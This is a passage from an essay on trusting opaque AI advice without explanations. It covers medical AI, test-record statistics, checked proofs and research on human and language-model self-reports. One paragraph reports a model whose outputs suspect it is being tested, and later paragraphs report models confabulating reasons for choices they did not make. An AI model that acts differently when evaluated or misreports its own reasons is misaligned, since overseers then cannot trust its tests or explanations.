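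To show why technical performance is not enough, he uses the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups (guessing scores 0.5). When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs.

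Durán still considers it unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the study of crime connects this with the distance between a person's eyes. He argues that transparency would not have helped either, because it could have shown which facial features led to each label but not whether those features are a reason to call anyone a criminal.

The example defends reliabilism against the charge that it accepts anything with a high score, but it also shows Durán relying on understanding. He can reject the network because he knows that it judges people by their faces alone, and knows enough about crime to see that this is hopeless. He needs to understand the inputs and the subject, but not the network's internal steps. The hospital can understand its own system in the same way, since scans and medical records plainly bear on whether back surgery will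 help. But that kind of understanding would not have caught the mistake about asthma, because asthma plainly bears on pneumonia too.

Durán admits he cannot fully say how people should weigh the indicators or resolve conflicts between them, so two hospitals could examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Patients cannot examine most of the evidence. Von Eschenbach argues that someone who accepts a system because experts have tested it is really trusting the experts. He does not object to this, and proposes that people trust the whole arrangement of designers, doctors and institutions around an AI system. He is therefore less opposed to opaque systems than his premises suggest.

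### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Some of the reliabilists' best examples come from medicine. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that after half a century of use, nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), which quotes London in order to answer him, adds other writers' examples, such as penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy. London concludes that whether something works matters more to patients than whether their doctor knows why. He argues that using a less accurate system puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

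The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people mostly want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified belief in an output or protection from discrimination, and that they can often get these in other ways. For example, a bank can check for discrimination by comparing how often its model wrongly refuses women and men. But such checks only cover harms that somebody has thought of measuring, which is the same problem the investor would face in listing all his concerns in advance.

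London's comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Researchers test a new drug by giving it to some patients at random and comparing their health with that of the other patients. Developers often test a medical AI system by comparing its output with the diagnoses in old records, which measures its accuracy but not whether patients do better. Hatherley and colleagues stress this gap, since a correct diagnosis helps only if doctors and patients respond well to it. But this is an argument for better tests, and a hospital could run the same kind of trial with an AI system without understanding the system any better.

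A long record of use can leave a serious risk undetected, as it did with aspirin. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before researchers, around 1980, linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal disease, by comparing children who had the syndrome with similar children who did not. Pharmacologists had by then known for about ten years how aspirin relieves pain, but this had not alerted them to the risk. People can understand how something achieves its main effect without being able to foresee its side effects.

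Hatherley and colleagues accept that the drug examples are a powerful objection to a complete ban on opaque systems. But they argue that a readable system can be preferable even if it is less accurate, because doctors may ignore advice they do not understand. Suppose doctors on their own are right in 80 of 100 cases. An opaque system is right in 95, but doctors follow it only half of the time, so they are right in 87.5 cases on average. A readable system is right in 90, and doctors follow it 90% of the time, so they are right in 89. Following London's rule would lead to the wrong choice here. The result depends on how often doctors follow each system, and if they followed both equally often, the opaque one would give better results.

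The dispute has since turned to causes. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, report that Florian Boge and Axel Mosig reject London's view and want medical explanations to contain testable causal hypotheses. They also describe Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that establishing a causal claim requires evidence of a mechanism as well as statistics.

The concern about causes is justified when a system recommends an intervention. The hospital's system might correctly predict that patients do well after back surgery, but only because surgeons had chosen to operate on the healthier ones. Advice to operate based on that prediction would be bad, even though the prediction was accurate. But a randomised trial can establish that following the advice helps patients even if nobody knows the mechanism, contrary to what Russo and Williamson argue.

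### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an exchange on whether trust in AI requires explanations. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, grants that some kinds of trust do. In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he gives the example of asking someone to look after a cat. If trusting the cat-sitter means believing that she acts from goodwill or a sense of obligation, the owner needs some understanding of why she acts as she does. But Baron thinks current AI systems have no minds, and therefore no goodwill or moral commitments, so it would be a mistake to trust them in this way even if someone could explain how they work.

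He then considers weaker kinds of trust. People can rely on something without constantly questioning whether they should, as most do with their cars. They can also give a system the authority to make certain decisions for them, an idea that *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* attributes to the philosopher Philip Nickel. Baron adds that people can then expect the system to work as its makers promised, and that if it does not, the makers may have done something wrong but the system has not.

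Baron argues that for these attitudes, good evidence that a system works is enough. He imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and learns over time that it is very good at recommending recipes she likes. She can reasonably rely on it although nobody can explain it, even in principle. Explanations are therefore necessary only for the kinds of trust that do not suit AI.

In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) takes Baron to claim that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning that past cases give them good reason to expect success in future ones. Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's summary, Fan claims that opacity disqualifies AI systems as appropriate objects of trust, so even a long record of success would not be enough. Robertson defends Baron,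 arguing that the case for his claim is stronger than Fan thinks.

Much depends on how often people have such a basis. The owner of the alien device has an unusually good one. She can try the device hundreds of times, she learns whether its advice was good by tasting the dish, and a mistake only spoils a dinner. The patient would have her operation once and would never learn how she would have felt without it. If the alien device recommended operations instead of recipes, far fewer people would be willing to rely on it, although they would understand it no less. This suggests that they care about the quality of the evidence rather than the missing explanation, which supports Baron against Fan. But it also limits Baron's conclusion to systems whose advice is backed by good evidence. Where such evidence is hard to get, it makes sense to ask for an explanation even if Fan's general principle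 is false.

Baron himself says that explanations make it easier to rely on a system, and that a society might do well to give up some efficiency for systems that people understand. The unquestioning attitude he describes also cannot suit everybody, because the patient can reasonably stop questioning the system only if somebody else, such as the hospital's safety officer, keeps questioning it.

### When explanation fails between ideal partners

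Requiring people to understand advice before they act on it assumes that a willing adviser can explain it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, challenge this assumption with a mathematical model. In the model, an explainer knows N concepts, and the listener shares K of them. The explainer has to connect a new idea to a concept they share. Both people are honest, both benefit if the explanation succeeds, and they communicate perfectly. Every concept in the explainer's mind connects to every other, so any shared concept will do. But neither person knows which concepts they share, so the explainer has to try concepts one at a time.

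On average this takes N/(K + 1) attempts, where N is the number of concepts the explainer has and K is the number the listener shares. An explainer with 300 concepts, ten of them shared, needs about 27 attempts. One with 3,000 concepts and the same ten shared needs about 273. Greater expertise therefore makes explanation slower unless the shared knowledge grows with it.

Each failure also suggests that the two share less than they had hoped. If they start by treating every possible amount of overlap as equally likely, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. Suppose a successful explanation is worth 20 minutes of a doctor's and patient's time, and each attempt takes six minutes. The expected benefit of an attempt falls from 10 minutes to 6.7 and then to 5, so they should give up after two failures, even though a third attempt might succeed.

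Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to choose between rejecting valuable advice and accepting it on trust. They regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a result without understanding it cannot easily adapt it or pass it on. To support that trust, they recommend that developers build verifiable track records in particular fields, just as people trust calculators because of their record of correct answers.

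The model shows that an explanation can fail even when the adviser is honest and right. Anyone who acts only on advice they understand will turn down some good advice, and may turn down more of it from the advisers who know most. The model does not establish how often explanations fail in practice, because a real doctor would ask the patient what she already knows instead of trying concepts blindly. It also does not follow that people should accept advice that nobody can explain to them, since they could decline it.

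### How much a clean record can show

If testing is to replace understanding, we need to know how much testing is enough. Suppose a system gives bad advice in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, so that one error does not make another more likely. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 3% error rate would get through 100 cases without an error about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), and a system with a higher error rate would do so less often.

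Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n cases, it is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. The bound is not an estimate of the actual error rate. A perfect system would pass all 100 cases, but a system that is wrong once in 200 cases would also pass them 61% of the time.

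A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 allows an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

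The table shows the most a schedule like this could establish, assuming the physicians found no errors. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the pilot.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A single error raises the bound from 3% to about 4.7% after 100 cases, and from 0.6% to almost 1% after 500. The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error, but people who supervise a mostly accurate system often miss some. If they noticed only half, the true bounds would be about twice as high. The bound also applies only to patients as a whole. If 25 of the first 500 patients were over 50, the error rate for that age group could be as high as 11% even if no errors had been found.

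Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. Most mistakes with acne creams do little, while a needless back operation can leave a patient worse off for life. *Inductive risk understanding and opaque machine learning models* argues that higher stakes call for stricter outside validation or for more transparency about how a model reaches its conclusions. Stricter validation can take a long time. If a hospital wanted to bring the bound for its spine system down to 0.1% and treated 150 such patients a year, it would need twenty years without a single error, and it would have replaced the system long before then.

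### What the record leaves out

Testing has the most trouble finding rare but grave errors. A system that makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 cases has a 95% chance of handling 500 cases without one. Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this debate uses, called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". He argued that they can be a reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, however rare they are. Durán replies that reliabilists can set conditions designed to prevent these errors, so that reliability does not depend only on how often errors occur.

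The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software bugs led to overdoses, illustrates what such conditions might be. Durán points out that its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, that its error messages were often cryptic, and that it had no backup to keep patients safe when the software failed. Better testing might have found the bugs. A backup that cut off the beam at a fixed dose would have protected patients even from bugs that nobody had found or understood. Utah's short list of permitted treatments similarly limits the damage that an unforeseen mistake can do.

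Testing is also only a good guide if future cases resemble past ones. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. The disagreement does not prove that Watson was wrong, since the local doctors could have been, but it does mean that the American results were not enough to show that Watson was reliable in those hospitals.

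*Beyond Explainability* (2025) therefore argues for validation both before and after deployment when explanations are limited. Checks after deployment can be slow to detect a small rise in errors. Suppose the physicians in Utah check 20 prescriptions a week. If the error rate suddenly rose to 10%, the first weekly sample would have an 88% chance of containing at least one error. If it rose to 2%, the chance would be only 33%, and the physicians might need several weeks to notice.

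An AI system, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested. Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that this Anthropic model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this, but methods that read a network's internals, such as the Jacobian lens, can sometimes reveal the suspicion.

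### Checking the answer itself

Sometimes people can check an answer without considering where it came from. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. It makes no difference whether the numbers came from a mathematician, an opaque neural network or a lucky guess.

Mathematicians can now check many proofs by computer. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms or earlier steps according to fixed rules. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. Radar Digital (December 2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the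 main theorems. Mathematicians can accept those theorems without knowing how the agents found the proof or how often the agents are wrong, because a checker that works properly rejects every faulty proof.

A checked proof can even outweigh expert opinion. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the number of calculations grows as the tables of numbers get larger, and many researchers expected it to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes the result, which includes a formal version of the exponent in Lean. With only the system's track record to go on, mathematicians could reasonably have sided with the experts.

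The part of Lean that checks proofs is small enough for experts to read, and it applies the same rules to every proof, so people who rely on it have not just exchanged one black box for another. People still need to understand the checker, even if they do not understand the system that found the proof. They also have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

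In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, objected to AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians may learn that a statement is true without gaining ideas they can use elsewhere, though this is no reason to doubt the theorems. Truong and colleagues similarly warn that people cannot adapt what they accept on trust.

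How much the objection applies to other advice depends on what people want from that advice. The patient wants to walk without pain, and she loses little if nobody learns anything from her case. Medical researchers lose more, because they want to know why surgery helps some patients and not others.

People can check an answer before acting on it if they have a clear standard for correctness and can apply it more easily than they could find the answer themselves. For example, they can check that a timetable has no clashes, that the arithmetic in a tax return is right, or that a contract contains a certain clause. Software is harder to check because a program can pass every test written for it and still fail on an untested input.

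People can judge some advice only by following it. This works for recipes and often for acne creams, since a patient can see after some weeks whether her skin has improved and, if not, try something else. It doesn't help someone deciding whether to have an irreversible operation. Sometimes following the advice prevents people from checking it. If a court keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he would commit a crime if released, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

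A lot of advice combines parts that people can check with parts they cannot. A radiologist can confirm that the patient's spine is narrowed in two places, and a pharmacist can look up whether her medicines interact. Nobody can confirm in the same way that these facts justify operating now. Buijsman recommends against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the output. He thinks opaque systems can still support important decisions in other roles, as long as people can explain the decision. For example, the hospital's system could mark places on the scan for the surgeon to examine, and she would then make a recommendation for her own reasons. The patient would depend less on the system's record and more on the surgeon's judgement.

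## Do we understand human advisers any better?

If the surgeon makes her own recommendation, the patient can ask for her reasons but cannot check whether those reasons produced the advice. Defendants are in the same position with judges, and job applicants with recruiters. Few people think this makes it unreasonable to rely on a surgeon or a judge. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are.

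Zerilli and colleagues find judges opaque too, though few people have to justify their decisions as formally. A sentencing judge can state how much weight she gave each factor, but nobody knows how she arrived at those weights. She may also decide which outcome would be fair and then search for precedents to support it. Courts of appeal rarely overturn her view of whether a witness was honest, because they did not see the witness themselves.

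Zerilli and colleagues still want everyday explanations. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her decision, and a full account of her brain would be no use to anyone. An AI system should likewise come with an account of which factors counted most, or of what would have changed the result. They think how closely others examine a decision should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. They allow one exception, which is that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

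The charge of a double standard combines a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim is that people's stated reasons reveal no more about the causes of their decisions than an AI system's explanations reveal about the causes of its own. The moral claim is that if people and AI systems are equally opaque, they should be held to the same standards.

### How well people know their own reasons

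*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which the researchers knew what had influenced people and could check whether the people knew it too. In one of them, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and did not notice that it had changed.

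*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position. Instead, people described differences they thought they had seen between the pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by looking inside themselves and finding its cause. Quality, unlike position, is a plausible reason to pick a pair of stockings. People's explanations are therefore correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. On this view, the surgeon is probably right that the narrowing on the scan influenced her, but she may not know that a bad result with another patient last week also influenced her.

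According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this evidence compares what individuals say with effects measured across groups. The group's choices show that position mattered to some people, but a particular person who took the pair on the right may have had another reason. If so, she was correct not to mention position.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoided this problem by studying each person's choices separately. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. The options differed in nine features, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each feature had influenced their choices, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights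 that best fit the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

About half of the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. The correlations without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. For each person, the researchers also paid an observer to work out the weights from that person's choices. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people are right about themselves only because they have sensible general theories, since observers have such theories too.

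But every feature in these studies was on the screen and a plausible reason to rent a home or watch a film, so we can learn little from them about influences like the position of the stockings. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the considerations in front of them, but they know much less about influences they wouldn't think of or wouldn't want to have, including the prejudices that worry critics of judges and recruiters.

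Choice-blindness experiments show that people can even give reasons for their choices that cannot be true. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Wu reports that people noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time and otherwise confidently justified a choice they had not made.

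The detection rate varies a good deal. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34% of the swaps when the faces were neutral and 18% when they were sad, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards. Wu repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI-written answers, and on four of the 20 trials the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant praised an answer as "specific and accurate" moments after rejecting it.

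Some of these people probably noticed something and kept quiet. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice rather than the text in front of them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people's pupils widened and found evidence that some detect a swap without reporting it. The choices also mattered little to the people who made them. A surgeon who had advised against an operation would surely notice a letter in her name recommending it. The experiments don't establish how often doctors or judges invent their reasons, but they do show that people can give fluent reasons for a decision they did not make, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the reasons are the real ones.

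### Why other people seem easier to understand

Even if the surgeon knew her own reasons perfectly, the patient might not understand them. People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and researchers have since found it for mechanical devices, natural phenomena and public policies. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether the illusion is stronger for human decision-makers than for algorithms.

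They ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited from a website where people do small tasks for pay. One was about predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole, another about judging job applicants from video interviews, and the third about diagnosing a disease from scans. In each experiment, half of the participants read that a person made the decision and half that an algorithm did. Everybody rated how well they understood how the decision-maker worked, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and had to explain it in detail, marking any gaps in their knowledge. Half did the rating first and half did the explaining first, which gave four groups of roughly 100 people per experiment.

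| Decision-maker | Average rating, rated first | Average rating, explained first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm for the judge's task | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm for the recruiter's task | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm for the radiologist's task | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People who had not yet tried to explain anything thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points. Among those who had tried, the gap was 0.19. For the recruiter, trying to explain reduced the gap by only about half, from 1.77 points to 0.80.

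Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection. People imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another person makes it in much the same way, but they are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm. If so, changing how well people think they could make the decision should change how well they think they understand the judge.

To test this, the researchers told half of another 400 people that ordinary people find reoffending fairly easy to predict and are pretty good at it. They told the other half that ordinary people find it very difficult and are very bad at it. This time everyone rated their understanding of the judge or the algorithm before and after giving an explanation. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among people told the task was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was hard. For the algorithm, the falls were 0.72 and 0.91, a difference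 that could be due to chance. People's confidence in their own method also correlated more strongly with their claimed understanding of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48).

In a further experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or an algorithm. This reduced the fall in claimed understanding of the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36 but had no clear effect for the algorithm. Even before explaining anything, these participants did not claim to understand the radiologist better than the algorithm.

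These experiments measure how well people feel they understand, not how well they actually do. They didn't test whether participants could predict a judge's decisions. Someone who can't explain how a judge thinks may still predict correctly that she will treat a third burglary more severely than a first. The participants also knew nothing about the particular judge or algorithm, whereas the patient can talk to her surgeon. The results explain why people object less to human opacity. They also show that feeling one understands a judge is a poor reason to rely on her, but not that judges are as opaque as algorithms.

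A false sense of understanding can affect which medical services people choose. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people. In one, described in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. After trying to explain how this worked, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood the dermatologist, but not the algorithm, which they already knew they did not understand.

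The researchers then showed some people a single diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm judges a mole by its asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. People who saw it felt they understood the algorithm better and became more willing to use it, but no less willing to see a doctor. Cadario and colleagues found that such explanations also worked in Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app, in a field study with a sample of 14,013.

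A diagram like this may help a patient who avoids an accurate system only because it seems mysterious. But it would reassure people just as well if the algorithm relied on something else, such as the ruler that doctors sometimes place next to a suspicious mole. The experiments measured how well people felt they understood the system and how willing they were to use it, and neither depends on whether the diagram shows how the algorithm actually works.

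### How well language models report their own reasons

Researchers have recently given language models versions of the same tests. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One character, Macbeth, was buying a flat. The researchers gave each character random weights for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included the characters' choices but never the weights.

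In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The answers correlated with the weights behind the models' actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the models had learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not given them.

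Plunkett and colleagues compare this with a best human result of about 0.80, from Morris and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the models had five features to report while the people had nine, and because the people's results ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Still, after the extra training, these 2024 models came close to people at reporting how much each listed feature counted.

Accurate reports need not come from introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report counts as introspective only if the model's internal state causes what the report says. Otherwise the model may be imitating the way people talk about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models meet this test, because the training on choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices correctly.

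Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This resembles the advantage people had over observers. But in a study by Song and colleagues, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. According to Wu, even the best models detected the addition only about 20% of the time.

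Wu also tested fifteen language models for choice blindness. Each model compared two answers, chose one and gave reasons, and the experimenter then calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants, because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. In a version where they had stated only their choice and no reasons, four models did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it, the typical model switched to the other answer in 91% of cases.

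Models can also give reasons for a choice that had no particular reason behind it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers randomly determined which of several options a model picked and left that pick in the conversation. The model's later explanations fitted whichever option it had picked. When the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model reported that reason correctly.

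The factual part of the charge is thus fairly well supported for language models. Explanations from both people and models include some accurate reasons and some invented ones, but researchers have much better ways to tell them apart in a model. They can give it the same case a thousand times and change one fact each time, which would not work with a surgeon, who would remember the case and soon tire of the repetition.

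### Is it fair to ask more of machines?

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh regard this difference as a reason to require more transparency from machines. Everyone in the debate agrees that important decisions should be as transparent as possible when this can be achieved without much sacrifice. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design, but nobody can do the same with a judge's brain, so under this principle the program should be more transparent than the judge.

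One example is the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the plane's software pushed it down. In everyday terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply, but investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, because engineers had to change that.

The example makes a good case for giving investigators and safety officers access to a system's design, but a weaker one for giving it to patients, who have no use for that detail. The example also involves conventional software, which engineers could read far more easily than a large neural network. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the demand for transparency can be relaxed if meeting it would mean going without a powerful but opaque system.

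Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but disputes the moral claim. He argues that the importance of opacity depends on what it hides. Human minds developed slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable and much alike across people. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data with different goals. A system might therefore carry out its instructions in a way that no person would consider, or discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for.

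Hill's argument also suggests that projection, or imagining oneself in another person's place, can work well if the two people think alike, although Bonezzi and colleagues treat it as the source of an illusion. The patient has never studied surgery, but she can safely assume that her surgeon would not recommend an operation because of a hospital's logo in the corner of the scan. A neural network might do so if most of the training scans with that logo came from severe cases. Nothing in her experience would lead her to suspect this error, and the surgeon may not suspect it either.

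Hill is too generous to people when he calls human opacity safe. Predictable prejudice still harms those it affects, and if most judges share a prejudice, an appeal to another judge won't help. His standard also doesn't favour people as such. He says that a new kind of human with unfamiliar and rapidly changing ways of thinking would deserve the same suspicion as AI. By the same reasoning, an AI system that stayed unchanged for years while people learned its weaknesses would deserve less suspicion, but people don't have time to learn the weaknesses of a model that a company replaces every few months.

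People are no longer the only advisers who can be questioned, since chatbots now answer follow-up questions at any length. But giving an answer still affects a person differently than it affects a chatbot. Some philosophers argue that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it later, an effect they call mindshaping. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will want to know why. She may therefore start to follow the rule she stated, even if it was not her real reason the first time.

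Choice-blindness research offers some support for this. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes earlier findings that people come to like a rejected option more after a swap makes it seem like their own choice. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. By contrast, a program that draws a heatmap of a network's output does not change the network. A chatbot's stated reason can influence the rest of the conversation, and *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an answer shown as its own but not to one credited to another model. But the reason does not carry over to the next patient unless the developer arranges this.

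This advantage of human advisers makes a surgeon's future advice more predictable, which helps her colleagues and later patients. But it does not make her explanation of today's advice true, and if the reason she invented was bad, she may now apply it to every patient.

Scale is often the first difference people mention between AI and human advisers, since one system can advise millions of patients and repeat the same mistake with all of them. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country, and that wide influence calls for closer scrutiny of whoever decides because it raises the stakes. That seems right in principle, but it overlooks that a patient who seeks a second opinion may get it from the same system.

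Suppose two surgeons each wrongly recommend an operation to 5% of the patients who don't need one, and their errors are independent. Both will give the wrong advice to 0.25% of these patients, or 250 in 100,000. If two hospitals instead use the same AI system, with the same 5% error rate, and it gives the same answer to the same scan, 5,000 in 100,000 will get the wrong advice twice. Real surgeons share textbooks and habits, so their figure would lie somewhere between these two. But once somebody discovers the system's error, the company can correct it everywhere at once, while thousands of surgeons would each have to learn to avoid it.

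In the patient's case, a double standard is harder to justify than the critics suppose. Her surgeon's ability to give reasons and her feeling that she understands the surgeon are weak grounds for preferring the surgeon's advice. She has better grounds for that preference because people know roughly how surgeons go wrong, and a second surgeon may not make the same mistake. The hospital can provide some of the same assurance for its AI system by searching for unexpected errors before using it and by getting second opinions from a person or from a system built on different data.

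## Do explanations help people decide when to follow AI advice?

A hospital can test its AI system thoroughly and still not know how good its doctors' decisions will be, because the doctors may or may not follow the system's advice. Suppose the system advises for or against back surgery in 100 cases and is right in 80. The doctor follows most of the advice, but rejects some that is right and accepts some that is wrong.

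| | Doctor follows | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | 64 right decisions | 16 wrong decisions (underreliance) |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | 12 wrong decisions (overreliance) | 8 right decisions |

There are only two options, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision. The doctor is therefore right in 64 + 8 = 72 cases, eight fewer than if she had approved every recommendation.

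She improves on the system only if she catches more mistakes than she adds. Here she catches 8 and adds 16. Improving on the system gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If it were right in 95 of 100 cases and she still caught 40% of its mistakes, she would catch two, and rejecting two of the 95 correct recommendations would cancel the benefit.

How often she follows the advice is a poor guide to how well she decides. In the table, she follows it in 76 cases. If she had chosen those cases at random, she would have been right about 66 times overall, and if she had chosen them perfectly, 96 times. Her supervision is only useful if she can tell good advice from bad, and many researchers hoped explanations would help people do this.

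### What people do with accurate advice

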